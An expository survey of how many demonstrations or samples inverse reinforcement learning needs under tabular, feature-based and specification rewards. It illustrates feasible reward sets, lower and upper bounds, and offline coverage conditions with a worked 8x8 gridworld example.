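# How many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs under different reward parameterisations

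## What is counted, and the ways to write down a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from records of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number according to how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and the learner searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. They derived algorithms for rewards stored as a table over states and for rewards that are a linear function of features. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the example of a labour economist who tries to infer workers'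 preferences by watching them choose between job offers.

Expert demonstrations are expensive to collect, so it matters how many a learner needs. The number depends on the unknown reward's parameterisation, meaning the form the reward takes. A common claim is that a reward with a separate number for every state needs demonstrations across most of the state space, while a handful is enough to learn a task rule such as "reach the charger without touching lava". Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a demonstration and what the learned reward will be used for.

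### The setting, and a small grid

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities sometimes also depend on the time step. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over an episode, whose length in steps is the horizon H. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A demonstration, or expert trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run of an expert's policy.

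The running example is an 8×8 grid in which each of the 64 tiles is a state. A robot can move north, south, east or west, and an episode lasts 15 steps. Some tiles are red (lava), yellow (a charging point), blue (water) or brown (a place to dry off), and the rest are plain. The colours and moves come from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), where the robot has to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one and, if it has stepped in water, dry off on a brown tile before it charges.

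### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the simplest version of the grid, there is one state with two actions, left and right, and the expert always goes left. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right explains the choice, as does 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, or −0.5 and −0.9. Zero for both also explains it, since an indifferent agent may go left every time. If the expert is optimal, its behaviour shows only that the reward for left is at least as high as the reward for right. Another thousand recordings of the same choice would not narrow the possibilities further.

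The pairs of numbers that satisfy this inequality form the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) define an IRL problem as an MDP without its reward, paired with the expert's policy, and aim to estimate the whole feasible set. The set always includes some useless rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the example of a constant reward, which cannot distinguish the expert's behaviour from any other.

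With several steps the ambiguity has more structure. A reward is feasible, in a formula that Metelli and colleagues take from earlier work, exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) · [the expert never takes a in s]

at every time step. Here s′ is the next state and E the average over where the action might lead. V is any assignment of numbers to states and times, with zero after the last step, and A(s, a) is any penalty of zero or more, which applies only to actions the expert avoids. The V terms do nothing to behaviour. A step from s to s′ pays V(s) − V(s′), the next step pays V(s′) − V(s″), and so on, so that over a whole episode everything cancels except the value of the starting state. Every route gets the same bonus, or the same average bonus when moves are random. This is the ambiguity known as potential shaping.

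On the grid, V has 64 × 15 = 960 free values. An expert with one fixed action per tile and time step avoids three other actions in each case, which gives 2,880 penalties. The values and penalties total 3,840, which is also the number of entries in a reward that depends on tile, move and time. So even complete knowledge of an optimal expert's policy determines only the signs of the penalties and fixes none of the reward's entries.

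A reward is either in the feasible set or outside it, and this test can be too coarse. In the two-action example, a reward of 0.99 for left and 1 for right falls outside the set, and so does a reward of 0 for left and 1 for right, though the first describes the expert far better. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) illustrates the problem with a diner who eats a muffin when cake is on offer. It replaces the yes-or-no test with the gap between the best achievable expected total under a candidate reward and what the expert's policy achieves under it. The gap is 0.01 for the first reward above and 1 for the second. A smaller gap means higher reward compatibility.

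### An expert who makes mistakes

People do not always take the best action, so much of the literature assumes a noisy expert. When each move has a certain outcome, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal totals are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula comes from choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the average features of the demonstrations, the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions. A later version covers random transitions by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its long-run value. Kang proves that a standard model in economics yields the same probabilities. In that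 model, the agent always picks the best option after a private random shock to each, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. No record of states and actions can therefore distinguish the two models.

If the expert goes left 73% of the time, the maximum-entropy model implies that left is worth 1 more than right, because e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The size of the preference can therefore be estimated from the frequencies, which is not possible with an optimal expert. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, the same 73% implies that the two actions are equal in value, since an optimal expert takes an action only when no other is better. Lazzati and colleagues stress that, in general, different assumptions about the expert lead to different reward estimates from the same policy. The maximum-entropy model still leaves some ambiguity, because adding a constant to the values of both actions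 changes no probability, and over several steps the V terms remain as free as before. It can also require more data, because estimating a frequency takes many visits to a state, whereas a single visit is enough to learn the action of an expert who never varies.

### Three quantities that go by the name of "samples"

Much of the confusion about how much data IRL needs arises because papers count different things. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) counts n independent expert trajectories, which is what most people mean by demonstrations. On the grid, one trajectory contains 15 of the expert's choices, all made on tiles the expert decided to visit.

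Other results count expert queries, in which the learner names a state and a time step and receives the action the expert would take there. Queries are stronger than demonstrations because the learner can ask about states that a competent expert never visits, such as the middle of the lava.

An environment sample is one observed transition, which shows the learner how the world responds to an action. It need not involve the expert, and a learner that already knows the transition probabilities needs none. Lazzati and colleagues count queries to the expert and queries to the environment separately, and their main sample complexities cover only the estimation of the transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues combine the two. Each of their samples is a query at a chosen state, action and time step that returns both a next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. The main version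 of their lower bound takes the expert's policy as known, so it bounds the number of samples needed to learn the environment and implies nothing directly about the number of demonstrations.

Arithmetic alone can't convert between these units, because the same number of observations can cover different parts of the state space. A sweep with one query for each tile, move and time step takes 3,840 queries, which is also the number of steps in 256 demonstrations. But if the expert avoids lava, those 256 demonstrations contain no observations from lava tiles. Visiting all 64 tiles would take at least five demonstrations, and five could be enough only if the expert deliberately tried to visit every tile. The quantity that matters is coverage, which is how much of the state space the data visit, weighted by its importance for the later task.

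### Three goals, and the meaning of ε and δ

The goal may be to recover the reward itself, as an explanation of what the expert values. Because more than one reward can fit the same behaviour, this means recovering either the feasible set or a single reward chosen from it by some rule.

Matching the expert's performance requires less than recovering the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A learner with this goal can even skip the reward and use behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning.

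People often learn a reward for the remaining goal, acting well in a changed environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a reward describes preferences compactly and remains a useful starting point when another agent's problem differs mildly, for instance by having additional states. But a reward can pass the performance test in one environment and fail in a nearly identical one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted a maximum-entropy reward to demonstrations of "recharge and avoid lava", with features for red tiles, yellow tiles and being wet. An agent that maximised this reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.69 per step, avoided the lava and reached a charger. They then removed one charging tile. With the same reward and discount, the agent's best route ran through the lava, although a safe route existed. This is a single case built to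 illustrate the fault, and another discount factor could have avoided it.

Theorems about any of these goals use two tolerances. ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. δ is needed because an unlucky batch of data can mislead any method. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is an error of at most 0.1 with probability at least 95%. The sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices for such a guarantee, or the number that every method needs to achieve it.

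How strict a given ε is depends on the error it limits. Metelli and colleagues compare sets of rewards, requiring every reward in the true feasible set to differ by at most ε from some reward in the estimated set at every state, action and time step, and vice versa. Someone who cares about performance measures the loss in total reward instead, and on the grid that total can range from −15 to 15. Metelli and colleagues prove that accuracy in the rewards carries over to performance, with an error that grows in proportion to the horizon, but good performance does not guarantee accurate rewards. In the two-action example, a learner that settles on 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right matches the expert perfectly and may still be far from the true rewards.

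### The forms of reward on the grid

A per-state, or tabular, reward has a separate free number for each tile, 64 in all. If the reward may also depend on the move, there are 256 numbers, and if it may also change between time steps, there are 3,840. Letting the reward change over time also adds ambiguity because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, the choice among equally good explanations can then arise again at every time step.

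A feature-based reward is a weighted sum of d given features of a state. If the features are the four colours, the learner has only four weights to find. All red tiles share one value, so evidence about one applies to all. Neural-network rewards replace the weighted sum with a flexible function of the features, and reward programs replace it with executable code.

A specification is a yes-or-no rule on whole trajectories. People usually write it as a formula in temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always so far" and "at least once") or as an automaton, a small machine that reads the trajectory step by step. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it as the set of trajectories that count as success. This definition allows very complex specifications. If every move succeeds, the robot has 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible action sequences from a given start, and an arbitrary specification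 is a separate yes or no for each. Identifying a specification takes far less information when it comes from a short list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a small grammar of formulas that gave them 930 candidates, and singling out one takes log₂ 930, or just under 10, bits.

Numbers and bits are different units. To compare them roughly, let each reward number take one of 16 levels, which requires 4 bits.

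| Form of reward | What the learner has to find | Bits, at 16 levels per number |
|---|---|---|
| One number per tile | 64 numbers | 256 |
| One per tile and move | 256 numbers | 1,024 |
| One per tile, move and time step | 3,840 numbers | 15,360 |
| Weighted colours | 4 weights | 16 |
| Specification from a list | 1 of 930 candidates | about 10 |

The rows also differ in what they can express. One robot crosses a blue tile, then a brown one, then a yellow one. Another crosses the same tiles in the order brown, blue, yellow, and so charges while wet. The drying rule accepts only the first run. But if the robots touch no other coloured tiles, their colour counts are equal, and any four weights give both runs the same total. A table with 64 entries cannot separate the runs either if the rest of their routes use the same tiles. One remedy is to add memory to the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and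 colleagues note that this rule needs two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has charged while wet, which would turn 64 states into as many as 256. In general, the number of states grows exponentially with the amount of history a task requires.

The counts in the table suggest a number of demonstrations, but they don't prove that this number is necessary or sufficient. A neural network that takes the four colour indicators as input and has one layer of 32 hidden units has 193 adjustable weights, three times the number of entries in the per-tile table. But it can produce at most five different rewards, one for each colour and one for plain tiles. The ten bits of the specification are no more reliable as a guide. Ten demonstrations would be enough if each halved the list of candidates, but a run that avoids red and reaches yellow is consistent with "avoid red", with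 "reach yellow" and with the two together. A hundred similar runs would leave all three on the list, so choosing among them requires a criterion other than consistency.

Describing the reward with fewer numbers can even make the estimation problem less stable. Metelli and colleagues show that when the reward may depend on the action, a small error in the transition probabilities moves the feasible set only a little. This is no longer true when the reward may depend only on the state. In their counterexample, the expert's action leads to a particular state with probability slightly above one half, but the estimated probability is slightly below one half. However small that error is, the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1.

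Lazzati and colleagues give an extreme case with a single unknown weight. The expert takes the same action in every state, or in every state but one. A single exception shrinks the feasible set from all non-negative weights to just zero. To rule out an exception, the learner has to query the expert in every state, so with 64 tiles it needs 64 queries to learn about one number. The exception matters little under reward compatibility, because it lowers the expert's expected reward by at most 1/64 if all tiles are equally likely starting points.

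## Theoretical bounds when every state has its own reward

Learning is easiest when the learner can query any state without having to travel there. This kind of access is called a generative model, and real learners rarely have it. Any lower bound on the number of samples needed with a generative model also applies to a learner with the same goal that can only watch demonstrations or move through the environment.

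### Finding one reward that fits

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a single reward, with one number per state, that makes the expert's policy optimal. Their learner starts with the complete policy and must estimate the transition probabilities. They discount later rewards by a factor γ per step instead of using a fixed horizon.

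Suppose the robot is on tile i and makes either the expert's move or some other move a, then follows the expert from there. Let F be the vector that gives, for each tile, the discounted number of visits after the expert's move minus the discounted number after a. The expert's move is at least as good as a exactly when F · R ≥ 0, where R is the vector of rewards. The grid has 64 tiles with three alternative moves on each, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 inequalities in 64 unknown rewards.

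A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the conditions for the expert's policy to be optimal, and in some problems it is the only reward that does. In other problems, non-zero rewards also satisfy them, but each leaves the expert's action tied with an alternative in at least one state. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities can then change which rewards fit, so no finite number of samples gives a guarantee. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume a margin condition called β-strict separability, which requires that some reward, with absolute values that sum to 1, satisfies F · R ≥ β > 0 for every state and every alternative action.

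Their algorithm picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖R‖₁, for which every *estimated* F · R is at least 1. Requiring 1 instead of 0 leaves room for error in the estimates. If each entry of F is off by at most η, the true F · R is at least 1 − η‖R‖₁. When η ≤ β/2, the margin β ensures that ‖R‖₁ is small enough to keep this bound non-negative. A learner that doesn't know β can still compute ‖R‖₁ afterwards and check whether η‖R‖₁ is well below 1.

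The abstract gives the sample complexity as O(n² log(nk)) for n states and k actions, or S² log(SA) in the notation used so far. The full condition on the number of samples m is

m ≥ (64 / αβ²) · ((S − 1)γ + 1)² / (1 − γ)⁴ · log(4SA/δ),

where α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step. Two of these factors matter a great deal. The probabilities of S different next states sum to 1, so α is at most 1/S, and 1/α contributes at least another factor of S. The margin can matter even more. In one of the experiments, with five states, five actions and β ≈ 0.0032, S² log(SA) is only about 80, but dividing by β² turns it into 7.9 million. And in the simpler version of the proof, where the learner may start in any state, m counts the transitions for *each* state and action, so the total is SA times larger.

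These samples are transitions, not demonstrations, because the method takes the expert's policy as an input. In their experiments, Komanduru and Honorio generated the transitions by choosing actions at random. They tested 30 random problems with five states and 30 with seven, and counted a trial as a success if the recovered reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. Their method succeeded in almost every trial once the number of samples slightly exceeded the predicted number, while Ng and Russell's linear programme did much worse on the same estimates.

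### A first lower bound

Two years later, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gave a bound in the other direction. It uses a family of problems with two actions each. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability. The other action's probabilities are nearly equal, with small deviations that differ from problem to problem. Each problem has its own reward, which makes the expert's action optimal in that problem and in none of the others. A learner that can't tell the problems apart therefore can't choose the right reward.

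In the simplest version there are n such problems. Identifying one of them takes about log n units of information, and one observed transition supplies only about 1/n of a unit. Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly from limited information, then gives a lower bound of order n log n transitions. With fewer, the learner picks the wrong problem at least half the time. For 64 states the formula gives about 26 transitions, although Komanduru and Honorio state the result for large n. The count in their proof is the length of a sampled trajectory, whereas Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories.

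The gap between the bounds is larger than the factor of roughly n that separates n log n from n² log(nk). The upper bound also depends on the margin, which shrinks as n grows in the lower-bound family, with β² ≈ 1/(2n³). Substituting this margin into the upper bound gives a bound of order n⁵ log(nk), before including the factor 1/α.

A second version of the lower bound keeps β explicit and is of order log n / (n²β²). For the seven-state, seven-action problem that Komanduru and Honorio tested, with β ≈ 0.0032, this bound is about 370 transitions, while n² log(nk)/β² is about 19 million. All five methods they tried succeeded less than half the time near the lower bound and improved only well above it. These results are consistent with the lower bound but suggest that it is far below the number of transitions needed.

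### Recovering every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues set a harder goal, the whole feasible set. Their measure of error from the previous section is the Hausdorff distance between the true set R and the estimated set R̂:

distance(R, R̂) = the larger of maxᵣ minᵣ̂ d(r, r̂) and maxᵣ̂ minᵣ d(r, r̂),

where r ranges over R and r̂ over R̂ (strictly, the outer maximum is a supremum). The inner distance d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between the two rewards at any state, action and time step.

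In the two-action example, suppose the expert goes left and the learner wrongly concludes that the expert goes right. The true set contains the reward of 1 for left and −1 for right. The learner's set contains only rewards that value right at least as highly as left, and the closest of these is 0 for both. The distance between the sets is 1, so a learner that guarantees ε = 0.1 makes this mistake with probability at most δ.

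Earlier work compared the sets through a reference pair of rewards, which is an easier problem. For a single reward, the learner needs to estimate accurately one average for each state and action, the expected future value after that action. When the target is the whole set, the guarantee has to hold even for the reward that makes the learner's errors largest. The learner then needs the full distribution over next states, which adds a factor of S to the bound. On the grid, this means estimating 63 free probabilities for each tile and move instead of one average.

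The learner's natural estimate is the feasible set of the estimated problem. Metelli and colleagues prove that its distance from the true set is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and time steps, of

(steps remaining) × (policy error + transition error).

The transition error is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The policy error is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. For this inequality to guarantee a distance of 0.1 on the grid, ρ must be at most about 0.053. With 15 steps remaining, the errors in the estimated probabilities for one move can then total at most 0.0035.

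This inequality applies when the reward can depend on state, action and time. Requiring the same reward at every time step would shorten the grid's table from 3,840 entries to 256, but it can make the feasible set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues give a pair of two-step problems with almost identical transition probabilities whose feasible sets, under this restriction, are at least 1/4 apart. As the probabilities get closer, telling the problems apart takes more and more samples, but the sets stay at least 1/4 apart. Therefore, no finite number of samples can guarantee an error below 1/8 on every such problem.

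The earlier counterexample for state-only rewards has the same consequence. The margin β of Komanduru and Honorio is close to zero in that example, and their bound grows without limit as β approaches zero. Imposing a fixed margin on every reward in the set doesn't help, because the estimated set is then empty in another example from Metelli and colleagues.

### Two ways to make the problem hard

The main result of Metelli and colleagues is a lower bound for rewards that may depend on state, action and time. Any learner that guarantees accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an expected number of samples of order

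H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε².

The factor H³ applies when the transition probabilities may change from one time step to the next. When they stay the same, as on the grid, it falls to H², and the bound with its constants is

(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5).

The two terms in the last bracket come from two different constructions.

The log(1/δ) term comes from a problem in which the learner must determine whether one action has slightly biased transitions. In most states, every action leads to one of two end states, "plus" or "minus", with equal probability, and the agent stays there for the rest of the episode. In one state, one action that the expert avoids may reach plus slightly more often.

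With H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the construction uses a probability of about 51.7% instead of 50%, a shift of 1/60. Suppose minus gives a reward of 1 per step and plus gives −1. Over the remaining 12 steps, the total rewards of the two end states differ by 24, so the shift lowers the biased action's expected return by 24/60 = 0.4. The expert's action is then still optimal if its immediate reward is 0.6 and the biased action's is 1. If the coin is fair, the expert's action needs at least as high an immediate reward as the other, and the nearest such reward function gives 0.8 to both. It is 0.2 away from the first, so no single estimate can be closer than 0.1 to both feasible sets.

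Telling these coins apart with δ = 1/32 takes at least 936 observations on average, according to the formula in the proof. A problem with 64 states and four actions can contain 60 such states, each with three actions that might be biased, so the learner has to check all 180 state-action pairs, which takes about 168,000 samples. If the bias could also be limited to a single time step, the learner would have to check each time step separately, which is where the additional factor of H comes from.

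The S term comes from a construction with many possible next states. The expert's action leads to all of them with equal probability. Every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner has to discover which. Getting a few next states wrong does little harm, but Metelli and colleagues show that with N next states there are at least 2^(N/5) patterns that differ from one another in a substantial fraction of positions. Identifying one of these takes at least N/5 bits. Since N is about half of S, the number of samples needed for each state and action grows in proportion to S, and the total grows as S². This holds even if the learner only has to be right half the time.

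For the grid's numbers, S = 64, A = 4, H = 15, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the theorem's formula gives

(1/512) × (225 × 64 × 4 / 0.01) × (1.73 + 12.8) ≈ 163,000 samples.

The S term accounts for 144,000 of these. Its proof has a gap, because it assumes a horizon of at least 131 while the theorem allows any horizon from 12 upwards. But the total for H = 15 doesn't depend on that term, because the coin construction alone gives 168,000 before Metelli and colleagues simplify its constants. At longer horizons, the S term matters more than the confidence. According to the formula, reducing δ from 1/32 to 1/1,000 raises the requirement by about 12%, while doubling the number of states almost quadruples it.

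### A simple method with the same rate

Metelli and colleagues prove that the sample complexity of a simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the algorithm recovers the feasible set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each round, it queries every combination of state, action and time step once, which takes 3,840 queries on the grid. It then updates the estimated transition probabilities and computes a confidence width for each combination. If the transition probabilities don't change over time, it pools the samples from different time steps. It stops when the largest width is at most ε. Because this algorithm nearly matches the lower bound, choosing queries more cleverly can't much improve how the number of samples grows with S, A, H or 1/ε in the worst case.

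The upper and lower bounds match in how they grow, but their constants differ greatly. With the same numbers as before, the upper bound is tens of billions of queries and the lower bound is 163,000, so the match is a poor guide to the actual number of queries on a small grid. The algorithm's confidence widths also depend only on the number of samples, not their values, so it makes as many queries in an easy environment as in a hard one of the same size.

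### Why 163,000 samples are not 163,000 demonstrations

The lower bound and the main version of the algorithm's guarantee both assume that the expert's policy is known, so they count environment samples. The only difficulty in the two constructions is finding out where actions lead. Dividing 163,000 samples by 15 steps per episode gives about 10,900 episodes, but these are not demonstrations.

Metelli and colleagues extend their analysis to an unknown policy in an appendix. In the inequality with ρ, the policy error depends only on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often, so the learner only has to know which actions the expert takes. If the learner knows that the expert always makes the same choice in a given state at a given time, one query is enough to reveal that choice. The whole grid then requires 64 queries if the expert's choices don't change over time, and 960 if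 they may change.

The learner can need far more queries if the expert sometimes varies its choice. Suppose the expert goes east on some tile 1% of the time. Assuming the expert is optimal, east must be as good as its usual move, but the learner needs about 345 queries on that tile to have a 97% chance of seeing the expert go east. If the expert went east only 0.1% of the time, the learner would need about ten times as many. The number of queries needed has no upper limit if the probability can be arbitrarily small.

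### States where nobody has observed the expert

The clearest result for expert data is Theorem 3.2 of *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which applies to linear MDPs. In these, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features of a state and action. Even with this structure, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to S, rather than depending only on d. This holds even when the expert is deterministic and the learner may query it in any state.

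The formula for feasible rewards shows why, at least for per-state rewards. Suppose the learner knows exactly how the grid works and has seen the expert's move on all 64 tiles except one, x. Its data fit two experts that move identically on the other 63 tiles, one going north on x and the other going east.

At the last time step there is no future reward, so the formula reduces to r(x, move) = V(x) − penalty, where only moves that the expert avoids carry a penalty. If the expert goes north, the feasible set contains a reward that assigns 1 to north on x and −1 to east. Rewards at earlier steps can cancel the benefit of being on x, so the expert's other moves remain optimal. If the expert goes east, every feasible reward assigns at least as much to east as to north. The closest such reward to the first one assigns 0 to both moves, so the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart.

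By the triangle inequality, the learner's single estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of the two sets. The learner can't tell from its data which expert it has observed, so if both are equally likely, it is wrong at least half the time. This holds however many environment samples it has and however often it has seen the expert on the other 63 tiles. A guarantee with ε and δ both below 0.5 is therefore impossible until the learner observes the expert at x. The same argument applies to every other tile, so the learner needs at least one observation of the expert on each, or at least S in total.

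Features don't remove the problem, as the earlier example with one unknown weight shows. However, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm for linear MDPs when the learner knows the expert's policy and which states it visits. The number of environment episodes this algorithm needs depends on d and H but not on S. The dependence on S thus comes from having to observe the expert. To avoid this dependence when the policy is unknown, they replace the feasible set with reward compatibility in the same paper.

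Demonstrations can't replace these queries if the expert avoids lava. Metelli and colleagues' definition requires the policy to be optimal in every state, so no number of such demonstrations determines the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues require optimality only from the starting states, which constrains the policy less in states the expert never reaches. To prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset, one has to assume enough coverage or accept a weaker goal.

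For this goal, the claim that per-state rewards need demonstrations across most of the state space is therefore correct and, if anything, understated. But far fewer expert observations than environment samples may be needed. If the expert is deterministic and its choices don't change over time, a 64-state problem takes 64 expert queries and, in the worst case, at least 163,000 environment samples.

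### Worst cases and ordinary problems

The lower bound of Metelli and colleagues means that every learner with the guarantee needs this many samples on some problem, but not necessarily on most problems. On the grid, if each move has one fixed outcome and the learner knows this, 256 queries (one for each tile and move) reveal all the transitions. The hard problems rely on near-even chances and on end states that hold the agent for the rest of the episode, which magnifies a tiny difference in probability. An ordinary route-finding task may have neither feature. Metelli and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case and leave open how to measure the difficulty of a particular problem.

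Komanduru and Honorio's random problems are closer to a typical case, and they still needed far more samples than the lower bound. But they had at most ten states and very small margins, so they give little indication of how many samples are needed in a large environment with clear differences between good and bad actions.

The goal also makes the bound strict, because the maximum in the distance d gives the same weight to a tile the robot crosses in every episode and one it could almost never reach. Metelli and colleagues note that this standard can't be applied to a learner limited to trajectories. They prove no lower bound for the easier goal of performing well under the true reward, and they leave open how their guarantee relates to methods that select a single reward, such as maximum entropy.

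The argument from unobserved states works on the ordinary grid with known moves, so it doesn't need a contrived environment. It does assume that the expert's choice on one tile may be unrelated to its choices on the others. It also counts an error on x in full even if the robot never goes there, though a learner that copies the expert's route around the lava loses no reward by being wrong about the best move inside it.

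## Theoretical bounds when the demonstrations are a fixed dataset

Most people who use IRL work in the offline setting, where they have a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and can't ask the expert for more. The learner can't choose which states appear in the data, so any guarantee has to depend on which states the demonstrations cover as well as on the number of demonstrations.

### Measuring coverage

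Let d(s, a) at time step h be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at that step. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy. It may be the expert's, but it may also belong to a beginner or to a robot that moves at random. The evaluated policy is the one for which the learned reward has to be accurate, and it is often the expert's own. For each state, action and time step, the coverage ratio is

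d(s, a) under the evaluated policy ÷ d(s, a) under the behaviour policy.

Suppose the evaluated policy goes east from a certain tile at step 6 in half of all episodes, and the behaviour policy does so in one episode out of twenty. The ratio of these two frequencies is 10. If the behaviour policy never makes this move, the ratio is infinite, and collecting more data from that policy won't help. The ratio is zero for any move the evaluated policy never makes.

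Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, add up these ratios over all states, actions and time steps, divide by HS (960 on the grid), and assume that the result is at most some number C\*. Some earlier work on ordinary offline reinforcement learning limits the largest ratio instead, which is stricter. If the data come from a deterministic expert and the evaluated policy is the expert's own, every ratio is 0 or 1 and at most one action per state and time step has a ratio of 1, so C\* = 1 is always large enough.

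The ratio compares probabilities, but a finite file can also miss states that the behaviour policy does visit. Suppose each observation shows one of the 64 tiles, drawn uniformly at random. When k tiles are still missing, the next draw shows a new one with probability k/64, so finding one takes 64/k draws on average. Seeing all the tiles takes

64 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64) ≈ 304 draws on average.

On average, the first 32 tiles take about 44 of these draws, and the last tile takes 64. Real demonstrations aren't uniform draws and may never include every tile.

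Rare states are a more realistic difficulty. If 1% of trajectories visit a state, n independent trajectories all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If a fraction ρ of trajectories visit the state, it takes ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)) trajectories to see it with probability 1 − δ. This is about 3,000 for ρ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The number of rare states matters much less than how rare they are. If 20 states are each visited by 1% of trajectories, 597 trajectories are enough to see all of them with 95% probability.

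### What the data leave open

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires the expert to be optimal only from the starting states, so its behaviour in states it never reaches doesn't matter.

Even so, a fixed dataset usually can't determine the feasible set, because the learner also has to know where the expert's rejected moves lead. In a two-step episode, for example, the expert always goes east from the starting tile onto a plain tile. A candidate reward gives 0 for going east, 0.5 for going north, −1 for any move made on a red tile at the second step and 0 for everything else. If north leads to a red tile, going north earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 for going east, so the candidate is feasible. If north leads to a plain tile, going north earns 0.5 and the candidate isn't feasible. Because the expert never goes north, no number of demonstrations can show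 which case is true.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two other sets, defined using every transition model that agrees with the true one on the moves the behaviour policy makes. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under all of these models, and the super-feasible set contains those feasible under at least one. The candidate above belongs only to the super-feasible set. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same kind of data. If the behaviour policy covers every state, action and time step, both sets equal the feasible set.

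### How many trajectories the two sets require

Their basic algorithm, IRLO, takes two datasets. The first contains demonstrations from a deterministic expert, which IRLO uses to list the states the expert visits at each time step and the action the expert takes in each. The second contains environment samples, collected by the behaviour policy, which IRLO uses to estimate where actions lead. The behaviour policy must sometimes take the expert's actions in the states the expert visits, though Lazzati and colleagues regard this condition as convenient rather than essential.

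Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is now the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any state at any given time step. This is the rare-state formula again. With ρ = 1% and δ = 5%, it gives the same 299. The accuracy ε doesn't appear, because once the learner has seen every state the expert visits, further demonstrations reveal nothing new about its moves.

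The number of behaviour trajectories does depend on ε. Its main term is of order

H³ · Z · ln(1/δ) · (ln(1/δ) + S′) / ε²,

where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behaviour policy reaches, and S′ is the largest number of states it reaches at any one time step. On the grid, a policy that wanders everywhere could have Z = 3,840 and S′ = 64, whereas an expert who follows one fixed route has Z = 15 and S′ = 1. With δ = 5%, the main term is about 4,300 times larger for the wanderer. But the comparison flatters the narrow dataset. It has fewer transitions to estimate, and the sets it yields are further apart, so it leaves more rewards undecided.

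The bound also relies on a lenient measure of error, which weights differences between rewards inside the covered region by how often the behaviour policy makes each move. If the learner instead needs accuracy on the worst move in every time step, H divided by the behaviour policy's smallest non-zero visiting probability replaces Z. A single move that appears in 0.01% of trajectories then raises this factor from 3,840 to 150,000.

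### Pessimism about which rewards fit

IRLO treats its estimated transition probabilities as exact, so with limited data its smaller set can include infeasible rewards and its larger set can omit feasible ones. Lazzati and colleagues correct this with a second algorithm, PIRLO, which puts a margin of error around each estimated probability. It keeps a reward in the smaller set only if the reward passes under every transition model within the margins, and removes a reward from the larger set only if it fails under all of them. This is a form of pessimism, which in offline learning means not favouring options that the data don't support.

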